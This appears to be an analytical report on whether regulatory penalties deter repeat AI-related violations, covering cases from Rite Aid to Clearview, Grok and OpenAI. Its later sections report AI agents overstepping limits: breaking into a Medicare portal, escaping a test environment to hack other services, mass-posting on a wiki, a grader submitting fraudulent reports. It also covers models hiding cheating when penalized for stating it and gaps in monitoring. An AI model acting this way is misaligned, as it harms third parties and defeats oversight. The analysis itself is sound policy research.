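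The complaint against Rite Aid treats its use of facial recognition as a first offense under the general ban on unfair practices, separate from the alleged breach of its 2010 order. The alleged breach concerned data security, although the case is often described as a company breaking its order by misusing AI. Rite Aid had not properly vetted the vendors that received personal data, had not required safeguards in their contracts, and had kept poor records. It carried out many vendor assessments orally, even for vendors it considered high risk.

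The AI failure broke a new rule, probably because of the same internal weakness. In both cases, Rite Aid relied on outside suppliers without checking them first. The FTC doesn't draw this connection, but it is specific enough to pass the test of a shared weakness because the same control was missing both times.

The 2010 order didn't fix that weakness, and it wasn't written to catch what went wrong in 2012. It covered the security of personal information, so an auditor could review every clause without checking whether the face matches were correct. Four or five audits should have taken place while the system was running. A regulator that writes an order to address one failure can easily miss a later one with the same cause.

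The replacement order, the FTC's *In the Matter of Rite Aid Corporation*, addresses the AI problem much more directly. Rite Aid had 45 days to delete the photos and any models or algorithms derived from them, and had to swear that it had done so. Before using any other automated biometric surveillance, it had to assess in writing how often the system would be wrong and what would happen to the people it misidentified, and repeat the assessment every year.

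Rite Aid closed before anyone could learn whether the FTC's order worked. When the FTC issued the order in March 2024, the company was already bankrupt, mainly because of competition, debt and opioid lawsuits. It filed for bankruptcy again in May 2025 and had closed its last 89 stores by October (Bacon, 2025, *Rite Aid closes all remaining stores after 63 years in business*). A database of enforcement actions would show no third violation, but that would not be evidence that the order had prevented one.

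### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a New York company, has copied tens of billions of photos from websites and social media. Its customers, mostly police forces, upload a picture of a face and get back matching photos with links to where they appeared. Regulators in several countries decided it had no right to collect the photos without asking, and most of them ordered it to stop collecting images of their residents and delete the ones it had.

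| Place | Action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Finding of illegality in early 2021, then orders from three provinces | Clearview had already left the market in 2020. It fought the orders in court, and a British Columbia court upheld that province's order in December 2024. |
| Australia | Order in November 2021 | Clearview appealed, then dropped its appeal in 2023. The regulator announced in 2024 that it would take no further action. |
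| Italy | €20 million fine in 2022 | No sign of payment |
| Greece | €20 million fine in 2022 | No sign of payment |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million fine in 2022 | A tribunal overturned the fine in 2023. A higher tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. |
| France | €20 million fine in 2022, plus €100,000 for each day of delay | A further €5.2 million in 2023, after Clearview failed to show that it had complied |
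| Netherlands | €30.5 million fine in 2024 | Clearview called the decision unenforceable and did not file an objection. |
| Illinois | Court settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union in 2022 | Clearview appears to have complied. |

Clearview's fines from the four EU countries total about €96 million. The company had so little cash that it settled a separate American class action by giving the plaintiffs a 23% stake, valued at about $52 million, which implies that the whole company was worth about $225 million. Relative to company size, the European fines are many times larger than the $5 billion that Facebook paid.

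Fines against Clearview AI in the EU have had little visible effect because the company, by its own account, has no offices or customers there, which leaves nothing to seize. The standard theory of deterrence needs an extra factor, the chance that the regulator can collect. Clearview's conduct is public, so detection is certain, but if the chance of collecting is close to zero, so is the expected penalty, however large the fine.

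A court could enforce the Illinois settlement, in which Clearview agreed not to give most private companies anywhere in the US access to its face database and not to sell to Illinois police for five years. Compliance was also fairly cheap, because Clearview could keep selling to police elsewhere, which was most of its business.

Two proceedings could change Clearview's position in Europe. The British ruling of October 2025 held that UK data protection law covers the company's work for foreign police and sent the rest of the appeal back to the lower tribunal. Later that month noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The Dutch authority had also said it was looking into whether it could hold the directors personally responsible. Threatening managers might work where fines have not, because managers may want to travel to Europe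 even if the company has no business there.

In OSHA's terms, Clearview's case is a failure to abate rather than a repeat violation, because the company never stopped the original conduct and each authority sanctioned the same database. A count of sanctions by organization would still rank Clearview among the worst repeat offenders in AI. The case is good evidence that fines don't deter a company that can refuse to pay them, but it provides almost no evidence about companies that have to pay.

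Regulators can reach Clearview's customers more easily than Clearview itself, so they may still be able to stop organizations from using a product when they can't act against its developer. Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police in 2021 because officers had used Clearview without authorization, and ordered training and new procedures. There is no public sign of a second case. Canada's federal police also stopped using the service.

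### X and the training of Grok

Grok is a chatbot built by xAI, which is under the same ownership as X, formerly Twitter. X was already under the FTC's 2022 order on privacy and security when European regulators took an interest in Grok.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, X's lead regulator in the EU, brought the first action over AI in August 2024, when it went to the High Court over the use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. X agreed to stop using posts collected between May 7 and August 1 that year. In September it made that commitment permanent, and the commission ended the case.

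Nothing public suggests that X broke this promise, which covered about twelve weeks of posts. But in April 2025 the commission opened a formal inquiry into whether X had lawfully used Europeans' public posts to train Grok. If the commission finds a breach, it would be a repeat under the same rule and with the same product, but with different data, so X could have committed it while keeping its promise.

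The undertaking was useful because it settled an urgent case within weeks, but it left the general question of legality open. The episode provides very little evidence about deterrence, because the company had no ruling that defined what was forbidden.

### The sexualized images of January 2026

In January 2026 users discovered that Grok would turn ordinary photos of real people, reportedly including children, into sexualized images, which spread widely on X. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists the responses, including investigations by the European Commission and, in February, a second Irish inquiry. That inquiry also covers whether X assessed the risks to people's data beforehand and built in safeguards.

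In the UK the case went to Ofcom, the communications regulator, which enforces the Online Safety Act. It contacted X on January 5 and opened an investigation a week later. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in extreme cases can ask a court to block a site.

On February 3, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating illegal images, because the Act covers only some chatbots and some of the images they create. It does not cover a chatbot that talks only to one user, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography. An image that a chatbot creates without searching the web is generally covered only if it is pornographic or if other users of the service can see it.

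This decision was Ofcom's own reading of the Act, not a court ruling, and Ofcom was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rule that services publishing pornography must check users' ages. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, overstates the decision by recording it as a determination that xAI was outside Ofcom's jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner's Office opened a data protection investigation into both X and xAI the same day.

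Because of this gap, repeat failures could go uncounted. If X blocks these images on the social network but people keep making them in the separate app, Ofcom could record the problem as solved. Similarly, when regulators cracked down on one plant, American companies shifted pollution to their other plants.

X and xAI announced restrictions in January, but they were incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualized images when prompted, even after users said the person shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that WIRED had found explicit fake images of prominent women still on Grok's platform. xAI removed the images WIRED found.

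On October 14 Ofcom stopped pursuing X over its duties to protect children and began concentrating on illegal content. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that, under certain conditions, accounts without a verified age could still see pornography on X that should have been behind an age check, a problem not directly related to the Grok reports. Ofcom dropped this part of the case because X fixed the problem immediately when Ofcom raised it. It made no finding on those duties and could return to them. X's company has also blocked pornography in the Grok app for UK internet addresses, but Punto Informatico's *Contenuti illegali su X* points out that anyone can get around the block with a VPN, which disguises a user's location.

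The age-check fix shows that enforcement can work without a penalty. Ofcom had gathered evidence under its formal powers and named a specific defect, and it could have imposed a very large fine. But because Ofcom made no finding, a similar failure next year would count as X's first. Regulators often have to choose between getting a quick fix and building a record that makes the next penalty larger.

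As of mid-October, nine months after opening the case, Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision, and the images remain an alleged failure. That failure may have the same cause as the training dispute, since critics say that in both cases X went ahead before properly assessing the risks, but no authority has made that finding.

### X's promises on hate and terror content

In May 2026, X made promises to Ofcom about posts by users, not AI. Some coverage conflates these promises with the Grok investigation, but Ofcom confirmed that the two are separate (Figueiredo, 2026, *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says*). Whether X keeps these promises is still relevant, because it could help predict what X might do about Grok.

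According to Ofcom (2026), X promised to review UK reports of suspected illegal hate and terror content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. It also promised to block UK access to accounts run by banned terrorist organizations, consult experts about its reporting system, and send Ofcom performance data every quarter for a year.

The Ofcom (2026) update of October 14 covers the first quarterly report. X met both time targets, and its average response time seems to have improved since early in the year, though press accounts of the update don't give the times. Ofcom plans to check the data with its own tests. It also doubted how well X's tools keep illegal material off the platform, and it heard mixed views on whether X was still working with outside experts.

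X could meet both targets and still review some reports very late. If it reviewed 85% of reports within six hours, the other 15% could take more than five days on average. The targets also measure only how fast X reviews a report, not whether the content disappears or comes back under another account. This is a common weakness of process clauses. Although X kept the promise Ofcom could measure, it remained unclear whether it had achieved the result Ofcom wanted.

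Better data may be coming. In February Ofcom demanded detailed figures from X, Meta and TikTok, including how many users had seen harmful content. All three challenged it in court, and X called the demand the most burdensome it had received from any regulator (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta, TikTok and X challenge Ofcom over Online Safety Act data demands*). They lost in the High Court on October 30 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Meta, TikTok, X lose legal challenge against British watchdog over online safety*). Exposure figures would be much more informative than review times, and they don't depend on users filing reports.

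### OpenAI and Replika in Italy

At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority said it would lift the order if OpenAI explained to people how it used their data, let them object to its use for training, added an age check and ran a public information campaign.

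OpenAI made the most urgent changes, and ChatGPT was back in Italy on April 28, much faster than in most of the cases in earlier sections. Each day of delay kept the company out of a national market, and the demands were specific and affordable. Other European authorities were also watching, so refusing in Italy could have led to similar orders elsewhere.

In December 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first establishing a legal basis, had not been open enough with users, had failed to report a data breach in March 2023 and had lacked a proper age check. Most of these findings concerned conduct from before the earlier restriction or around the same time, so the fine mainly concluded the first case, though a list of penalties would make it look like a repeat. The exception appears to be the information campaign, which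 the authority said OpenAI had not carried out as ordered.

A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025 while OpenAI appealed, and reportedly annulled it a year later. The temporary ban changed OpenAI's service within a month, while the fine, which came 21 months after the ban, had no effect on the company's finances. This case shows that a temporary ban can take effect much faster than a fine, but a single case can't show that bans work better.

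The same authority took a similar approach to Replika, a chatbot made by the American company Luka that acts as a friend or romantic partner. It blocked Replika in February 2023, citing risks to children and the lack of any real age check. Luka made changes, but in 2025 the authority fined it €5 million and said that its new age check was still deficient in several ways. This is closer to a failure to abate, because Luka had not fully fixed the same product's breach of the same rule.

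### Organizations that seem to have complied

When companies obey an order, it rarely makes the news, so examples are harder to find. The best documented one involves Meta, which also has one of the worst records on privacy.

In June 2022 Meta settled with the US Justice Department over its system for delivering housing ads. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated by deciding who saw an ad partly by characteristics such as race and sex. Meta had to scrap one ad-targeting tool by the end of the year and build a system to narrow the demographic gap between the people eligible to see an ad and the people who saw it. The two sides then agreed on targets. For example, by the end of 2023 the gap had to be no more than 10 percentage points by sex for about 92% of the ads covered, and by estimated race or ethnicity for about 81%. An outside reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse,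 checked the results and reported publicly that Meta was meeting the targets.

Unlike the 2012 Facebook privacy order, the settlement required a result rather than a process, didn't let Meta choose the measure on its own, and had someone outside the company check the numbers. Discrimination in ad delivery is also easier to measure than privacy, so the approach may not transfer well to other AI failures. The settlement was due to end in June 2026. Once the outside checks stop, Meta could let the gap widen again, and outsiders would find that hard to see without Meta's data.

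Several smaller companies have had no reported second case:

- Everalbum, a photo storage app, settled with the FTC in 2021 over its use of customers' photos to develop facial recognition. It had to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts and the models it had built from users' photos. The app had already shut down, and the company went on selling facial recognition under the name Paravision.
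- Avast sold antivirus software that promised to protect users' privacy, and sold their browsing records to more than 100 customers through a subsidiary. It closed the subsidiary after receiving the FTC's first formal demand for information, years before any order, according to the FTC's *Avast Limited et al.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2024). The later order cost it $16.5 million and required the deletion of models and algorithms built on the data. It was a case about data sales more than AI.

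In both of these cases, the business at the center of the complaint had ended before the FTC issued its order. The order therefore could not have caused it to end, although at Avast the investigation probably did. People outside the FTC can't easily check whether the companies deleted the models or only hid them.

A clean record is also weak evidence that an order worked when regulators detect few breaches. Suppose that five small AI companies are under orders that have no effect, each has a 20% chance of a breach every year, and the regulator catches one breach in ten. The chance that all five go two years without a second case is about 82%. If the orders halved the breach rate, that chance would be about 90%. Two years without a second case at five companies therefore hardly help to tell an ineffective order from an effective one.

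### The Rytr order and its withdrawal

Rytr sells an AI writing assistant that had a feature for generating customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC alleged that the feature produced detailed reviews with claims unrelated to the user's input, and that some subscribers had used it to generate tens of thousands of reviews. The final order, issued that December, barred Rytr from selling any service that generated reviews or testimonials but imposed no fine.

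A year later the FTC set the order aside, saying that the complaint had not properly alleged a violation of the law and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The decision followed the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the White House told the FTC to review its past orders for such burdens. Two commissioners had dissented in 2024, arguing that a tool isn't illegal just because some customers could misuse it. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, was chairman when the FTC set the order aside.

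Rytr has no repeat violation to classify, and there can't easily be one now that the order against it has been withdrawn. If Rytr brought back the same feature, it would not be breaking any order, so a researcher counting second violations would not count it. We can infer little from the withdrawal about whether the order worked while it was in force, since there is no public evidence that Rytr broke it.

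The effect on other companies could be larger. If a company thinks its order has a one in four chance of being set aside before the FTC would enforce it, the penalty it expects for a breach falls by a quarter. But Rytr's order was unusual because two of the five commissioners had rejected its legal basis from the start. Rite Aid's settlement passed 3–0, though all three votes came from Democrats. A company whose order rests on well-documented harm probably has less reason to expect that it will be set aside.

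Cases that courts or regulators dropped for other reasons affect the record similarly. Australia's order against Clearview is still formally in force, although the regulator has stopped pursuing it. OpenAI's fine in Italy would no longer appear in a count of valid sanctions.

### What these cases can support

This section covers actions against nine organizations: Rite Aid, Clearview, X, OpenAI, Luka, Meta, Everalbum, Avast and Rytr (ten if the Swedish police are counted). Four of the nine, Rite Aid, Clearview, OpenAI and Luka, allegedly broke an order or failed to fix the original problem, though OpenAI's alleged lapse was mainly failing to carry out the information campaign. Even if the nine were a random sample, four in nine would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14% to 79%.

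These organizations are far from a random sample. Rite Aid is included because it had a second case, and its first order had nothing to do with AI. Dozens of other companies were under FTC data security orders in the 2010s, and some of them surely adopted AI without trouble, but nobody has a list of those that did. Clearview is famous because it ignored its fines. Most of the companies in the group that complied are classified that way partly because nobody has reported otherwise.

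The outcomes are also hard to compare, because "no second case" covers a company that reformed, one that went bankrupt, one whose order is no longer in force and one whose regulator is still investigating. No case has a comparison group either. For example, OpenAI might have added a way for people to object to the use of their data in training even without enforcement, as competitors did the same.

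Case histories are better for ruling out sweeping claims. Clearview's case shows that a fine can be large relative to the company and still change nothing. OpenAI's first month in Italy and X's age-check fix show that AI companies sometimes change quickly under pressure, so they don't always try to wait regulators out. Rite Aid's case shows that an order can run for a decade, with regular audits, while the weakness it was meant to remove causes harm in a part of the business that the order doesn't mention.

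Judging from these cases, companies may also respond most reliably when the demand is specific and the regulator can cut off something they need, such as access to a market. Google's response to the French daily penalty over cookies fits this pattern. But regulators may make specific demands mainly where the fix is easy, and companies are more likely to make easy fixes anyway.

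## Whether the evidence carries over to AI developers and deployers

Nine case histories can't measure how enforcement changes AI companies, so any general conclusion has to rely on evidence from paper mills, workplaces and banks. This assumes that AI resembles those fields in five ways, and the resemblance is closer for deployers than for developers.

| Assumption | Developers | Deployers |
|---|---|---|
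| Someone can detect the failure | Mostly the developer itself, often late | Outsiders sometimes, if they know that an AI system was involved |
| The rule is specific enough to break twice | Often not | Usually |
| The organization and its product stay comparable over time | Barely | Fairly well |
| A known fix exists | For missing controls, but not for much of what models do | Usually, since the deployer can stop using the system |
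| A penalty can outweigh the gain from moving fast | Difficult for the largest companies | Usually |

### Detecting a failure

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Australia's public health insurance, Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the aftermath from documents released in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's inbox for public tips. The company took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least 29 more to report it.

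OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the prime minister still criticized the company's response.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model could use tools. That gap probably explains part of the delay. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and all evaluations that give its stronger models tools.

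Paper mills also report on themselves, but they report on a fixed list of pollutants every month, even when nothing has gone wrong. OpenAI decided what to look for and when to publish its findings.

Outsiders can sometimes detect a developer's failures without its help. In September 2026, researchers found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers and rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They could do this only because the agents had posted on a public site that kept its history.

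Deployers' failures tend to hurt people outside the organization, who can complain. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, analyzed 499 public incidents and found that most arose from how people used a system and harmed someone other than the user. But a rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software made the decision, and so may not know to complain. Li and colleagues also point out that harms that build up slowly rarely become "incidents".

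Deployers can't rely on the developer to catch every problem. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for businesses that build on its models, warns that its monitoring can miss problems and advises them to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for important actions. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) notes that no single organization sees every sign of trouble, and cites a study of AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

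When a regulator rarely audits, companies also learn not to expect an audit. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to act. Suppose a company thinks its regulator is equally likely to audit 30% of firms a year or only 5%. After five years without an audit, the company should put the chance that the rate is 5% at 82%, and the audit risk it expects falls from 17.5% a year to about 9.5%. In the model, this drop in expected risk can lead firms to start violating even when a capable inspector is trying as hard as possible. An audit that finds nothing still helps, because it shows that the inspector can carry one out.

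The model ends when the inspector first detects a violation, so it describes a firm's behavior before its first sanction but not after. Most AI companies have not yet been sanctioned.

### What incident records can show about repeat offenders

The AI Incident Database lets readers look up incidents by organization, but the number of entries under a name doesn't reliably show whether an organization repeated a failure. Its *Services Australia* page lists the agency as the victim of OpenAI's agent, and also as the deployer in a 2023 case in which a journalist got into his own government account with an AI imitation of his voice. Counting entries by name would give Services Australia two incidents, though they have almost nothing in common.

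*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) studied all 962 incidents in the database as of March 2025 and the 4,743 reports about them. Editors had tagged 163 of these reports, covering 48 incidents, as responses from the organizations responsible. Only five were official statements that the organization had volunteered. Most of the others recorded reactions from victims, campaigners and lawmakers, or quotes that journalists had requested. None of the five explained what the organization had learned or what it would do differently, so the database can rarely show whether anyone fixed the first failure.

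The Detroit police department is one of the few deployers with a recorded change. It made three false arrests after facial recognition errors and settled a lawsuit over one of them in 2024. The department promised more safeguards but defended the technology. All three arrests came before the settlement, so they are a recurring failure but not a repeat failure after an enforcement action. Whether the settlement worked depends on whether the department makes more such arrests, and the database would record those only if a reporter found out about them.

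Kumar and colleagues handled duplicates more carefully in the Agent Incident Registry. They started with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source and merged 115 into other records, leaving 487. They warn against using the registry to rank vendors, because companies with good disclosure programs look worse and people seldom report safeguards that worked. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources don't show how the safeguards performed.

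None of these collections can be used to calculate a failure rate, because they lack both the number of failures and the number of chances to fail.

- *Chances to fail.* Richards and colleagues counted 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes. That could mean that the driving software is dangerous or that it drives a great many miles.
- *Failures.* Suppose two developers each have ten failures. One publishes eight and the other publishes one. The honest developer appears to have seven repeats and the secretive one none.
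- *What counts as one.* Sidhu and colleagues list as an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. At the other extreme, the OECD's *OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Experience Temporary File Upload Outage* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor for about four hours of failed uploads that did nothing worse than annoy people.

Statisticians can estimate a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. If one list has 100 incidents, another has 80, and 40 appear on both, the estimated total is 100 × 80 / 40 = 200. But the method assumes that the lists are independent. If both lists come from news stories, and journalists covered only 200 of 1,000 incidents, the estimate is still 200 and misses the other 800. Kumar and colleagues reject the method for this reason.

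These records can still establish a minimum number of failures. If two well-documented incidents at one company share a cause, the company has failed at least twice, even if other failures went unreported. That is enough to disprove its claim that it fixed the problem, but not to show that fined companies repeat failures less often than others.

### Rules specific enough to break twice

A paper mill's permit names a pollutant and a limit, whereas AI developers often work under rules that they partly wrote themselves. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to meet its duties under California's law on advanced AI and the EU AI Act, and OpenAI expects to update it as its processes and the regulations change. Such frameworks need updating as models advance, but if a company breaks a commitment in one version and the next version words it differently, a regulator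 may struggle to show that a later failure breaks the same rule.

Some duties had no agreed content, so a company could hardly be said to have breached them repeatedly. After the wiki posts came to light, OpenAI wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for disclosing such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, the earliest from January. If a regulator had sanctioned OpenAI over the January case, it could have counted the other 18 as repeats because the agents did something unauthorized each time. It could also have counted one continuing failure to monitor agents properly, which OSHA would treat as a failure to abate. Counting by the specific control that was missing might give a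 number in between. The count would depend almost entirely on how the first order described OpenAI's duty.

Deployers can more easily tell what the rule is than developers can, because much of the law that applies to deployers is older than their AI systems. A lender must not discriminate, whether a clerk or a model makes the decision, and a second discriminatory model breaks the same rule as the first. Enforcement evidence from other fields should therefore carry over better to deployers on this point.

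### A company that keeps changing

The studies of mills and factories compare each site with its own past, which works because a mill makes roughly the same product with roughly the same equipment for decades. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI replaced its GPT-5.6 Sol models with GPT-6 Astra, which has much stronger hacking abilities. Comparing the company before and after a sanction would also mean comparing two different products.

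Growth in use causes a similar problem. Suppose a developer's agents cause four serious failures per million tasks and carry out a million tasks a month. After a regulator fines it, the developer halves its failure rate, but customers start using the agents five times as much. The agents now cause ten failures a month instead of four. The developer's controls have improved but the public is worse off, so a researcher has to decide whether the fine was supposed to reduce the failure rate or the number of failures.

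Hospitals, lenders and police forces change more slowly than AI developers and do much the same work each year, but their vendors can still change the software they use. A hospital that does nothing after a fine may improve because its vendor shipped a better version, or get worse because the vendor shipped a worse one.

### Fixes that exist and fixes that don't

Mills know how to clean wastewater and employers know how to put a guard on a machine, but nobody knows a complete fix for AI models that take actions their developers didn't want, as Forlini notes. Sometimes developers can't even find the cause. After an April 2025 update made OpenAI's GPT-4o model flatter its users, OpenAI could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause it, according to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025).

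An obvious fix can also make things worse. Ezell and colleagues cite research showing that if developers penalize a model for written reasoning about cheating, it may keep cheating without writing it down. A regulator that ordered a company to eliminate such reasoning could therefore make the model more dangerous while its record looked clean.

However, failures in the governance duties to assess, control, monitor and disclose have known fixes. One of OpenAI's agents downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had tried to block it. An automated grader then marked some of the agent's responses as correct, which could reward the behavior in training. OpenAI can't guarantee that its next model won't try the same thing, but by October it reported that it had cut off the live internet during training and evaluation, improved the grading and started monitoring every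 run.

The controls aren't perfect either. In a case dated October 6, after OpenAI had tightened security in August, one of its automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings. A developer can therefore obey an order that requires specific controls, but it will break an order that requires perfect behavior again, no matter how hard it tries.

Deployers usually can't retrain a model, but they can stop using it, which is much less expensive for them than withdrawing it would be for its developer. They can also test it before using it, limit what it can access, or require a person to approve its actions.

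### Penalties against the value of speed

In standard deterrence theory, a penalty deters a violation when the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught exceeds the gain. For a leading AI developer, that gain can be very large. Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue can launch a model two weeks sooner by skipping a safety check, and the head start is worth $400 million. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion, or 20% of revenue, to deter the company. The maximum fine under the General Data Protection Regulation is 4% of revenue, or $800 million here, which would be enough only if the chance of getting caught were above 50%.

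This calculation leaves out what the company stands to lose from the failure itself. Let q be the chance that skipping the check leads to a serious incident and L the company's own loss if it does. The company should then do the check if

$$p \times F + q \times L > G$$

If q × L is $300 million, the expected fine has to cover only the remaining $100 million, so at the same 10% chance the fine itself must exceed $1 billion, or 5% of revenue.

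OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 suggests that q × L can be large. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also accepted monitoring that uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. No fine required any of this. But OpenAI acted after an incident had made the danger clear. It had left some runs unmonitored before then, so it may have underestimated q. A penalty is most useful when a company makes that mistake.

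Ordinary fines look more adequate for deployers than for developers, because skipping a test usually saves deployers far less. If the chance of getting caught is 10%, a fine has to exceed ten times the saving to deter, which a large bank could realistically pay. Small deployers may not be able to pay that much, and a company with no assets in the regulator's country, such as Clearview AI in Europe, may refuse to pay.

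### Does punishment teach companies to hide failures?

Developers find most of their own failures, so a regulator that punishes what they report may only teach them to stop reporting. The worry is reasonable. A company that has found its own failure will pay a cost R if it reports it. If it stays quiet, it will pay H with probability p. It saves money by reporting only when

$$R < p \times H$$

Suppose a company that hides a failure has a 10% chance of being caught and fined €10 million. On average, reporting the failure then saves money only if it costs the company less than €1 million, including the cost of bad press. Regulators can encourage reports by going easy on failures that companies report, by punishing concealment much more than the failure itself, or both. If the fine for a hidden failure were €40 million, reporting at a cost of €1 million would save money on average even if the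 chance of discovery were only 3%.

Aviation is the usual model for lenient enforcement. Pilots and other staff send confidential reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days generally avoids a penalty. But even this no-blame scheme denies the exemption to repeat offenders, meaning anyone the aviation regulator has found in violation during the previous five years. The reports are useful for learning how things go wrong, but Kumar and colleagues note that NASA itself warns against using them to estimate how often.

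Under a similar EPA policy, a company that promptly reports and fixes its own violation can avoid most or all of the punitive part of the fine, unless it had the same or a closely related violation at that site in the past three years. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Short and Toffel, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance, though they may have been more conscientious to begin with. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) found that the violations companies disclosed tended to be minor.

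On this evidence, leniency and punishment work together, since companies confess more when they expect to get caught. But the evidence comes from factories that inspectors can visit, and the threat behind a similar policy for AI developers would be weaker. Sidhu and colleagues point out that AI has no widely used system for reporting near misses, whether or not it blames those who report them.

Companies also hide failures when no regulator is threatening a fine. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters had published a story about it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them, but the employees had accused executives. No regulator appears to have been threatening a fine over the wiki, so fear of embarrassment alone may have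 kept the company quiet, and a no-blame policy wouldn't remove that fear.

Disclosure then sped up. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident on September 5 and emailed Services Australia five days later, about a month after its security team had recorded the Medicare breach. By September 16 it had published six more incidents and was introducing a new internal process for reporting them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Publicity probably hastened these steps, though OpenAI may have already planned some of them, since it had promised in August to publish what it learned from an earlier incident.

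### Improvement without a sanction

That earlier incident happened in July, when OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said it paused in August because of this incident and early evidence that its next model might have a critical level of hacking ability. It did not mention a regulator.

Between June and October, OpenAI went from being unmonitored to being closely monitored, but it made many of the changes in August, before the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach. If Australia had fined OpenAI in late September, soon after learning of the breach, a researcher comparing June with October could easily have credited the fine with the changes.

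The number of incidents would probably appear to fall too. Most of OpenAI's 19 published cases date from May or June, and only a few are more recent. Some of that drop may be real, but three of the four cases OpenAI published in mid-October had happened in June, and the company did not learn of them until August or September. If a company has five incidents every month and takes three months to find and publish each one, a reader in mid-October sees five for every month up to June, two or three for July and none since, even though the rate of incidents has not changed.

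Running the same test on successive models wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose one model goes outside its test environment without permission in 40% of scenarios, and its successor does so in 4%. Better training alone could produce that 90% reduction, which is larger than the effect of a fine on paper mills. If a regulator had sanctioned the developer between the two releases, anyone who simply compared the two rates would attribute the whole reduction to the sanction.

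Part of the reduction might not be real, because the newer model might be better at recognizing a test and behave differently elsewhere. The 40% might also have been an unusually bad result. A regulator would be most likely to act after a result like that, and regression to the mean would then make its action look more effective than it was.

Developers that haven't been sanctioned may still be under pressure to improve. By its own account, OpenAI was discussing misalignment incidents with dozens of government agencies by September, and Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027. If developers tighten their controls because they expect enforcement, comparing sanctioned and unsanctioned developers will understate the effect of enforcement, as it did with neighboring paper mills.

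Deployers make a better comparison than developers. When a vendor improves its product, fined and unfined customers generally get the new version at about the same time. If two hospital groups use the same system and only the fined one starts catching the system's errors, the new version can't be the reason for the difference.

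## How AI laws treat a second violation, and what the evidence recommends

US air pollution regulators inspect and fine repeat violators more heavily, and the evidence suggests that this works. Most AI laws don't take this approach. The EU AI Act allows very large fines but doesn't list a company's past violations among the factors for setting them. New York's new law raises the maximum fine to $3 million for later violations, but a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in about 80 minutes.

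### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Through its AI Office, it can demand documents, test models, order fixes and impose fines (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Article 101 of the Act caps fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the cap is €600 million. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company has made, but the article does not list earlier breaches as a factor.

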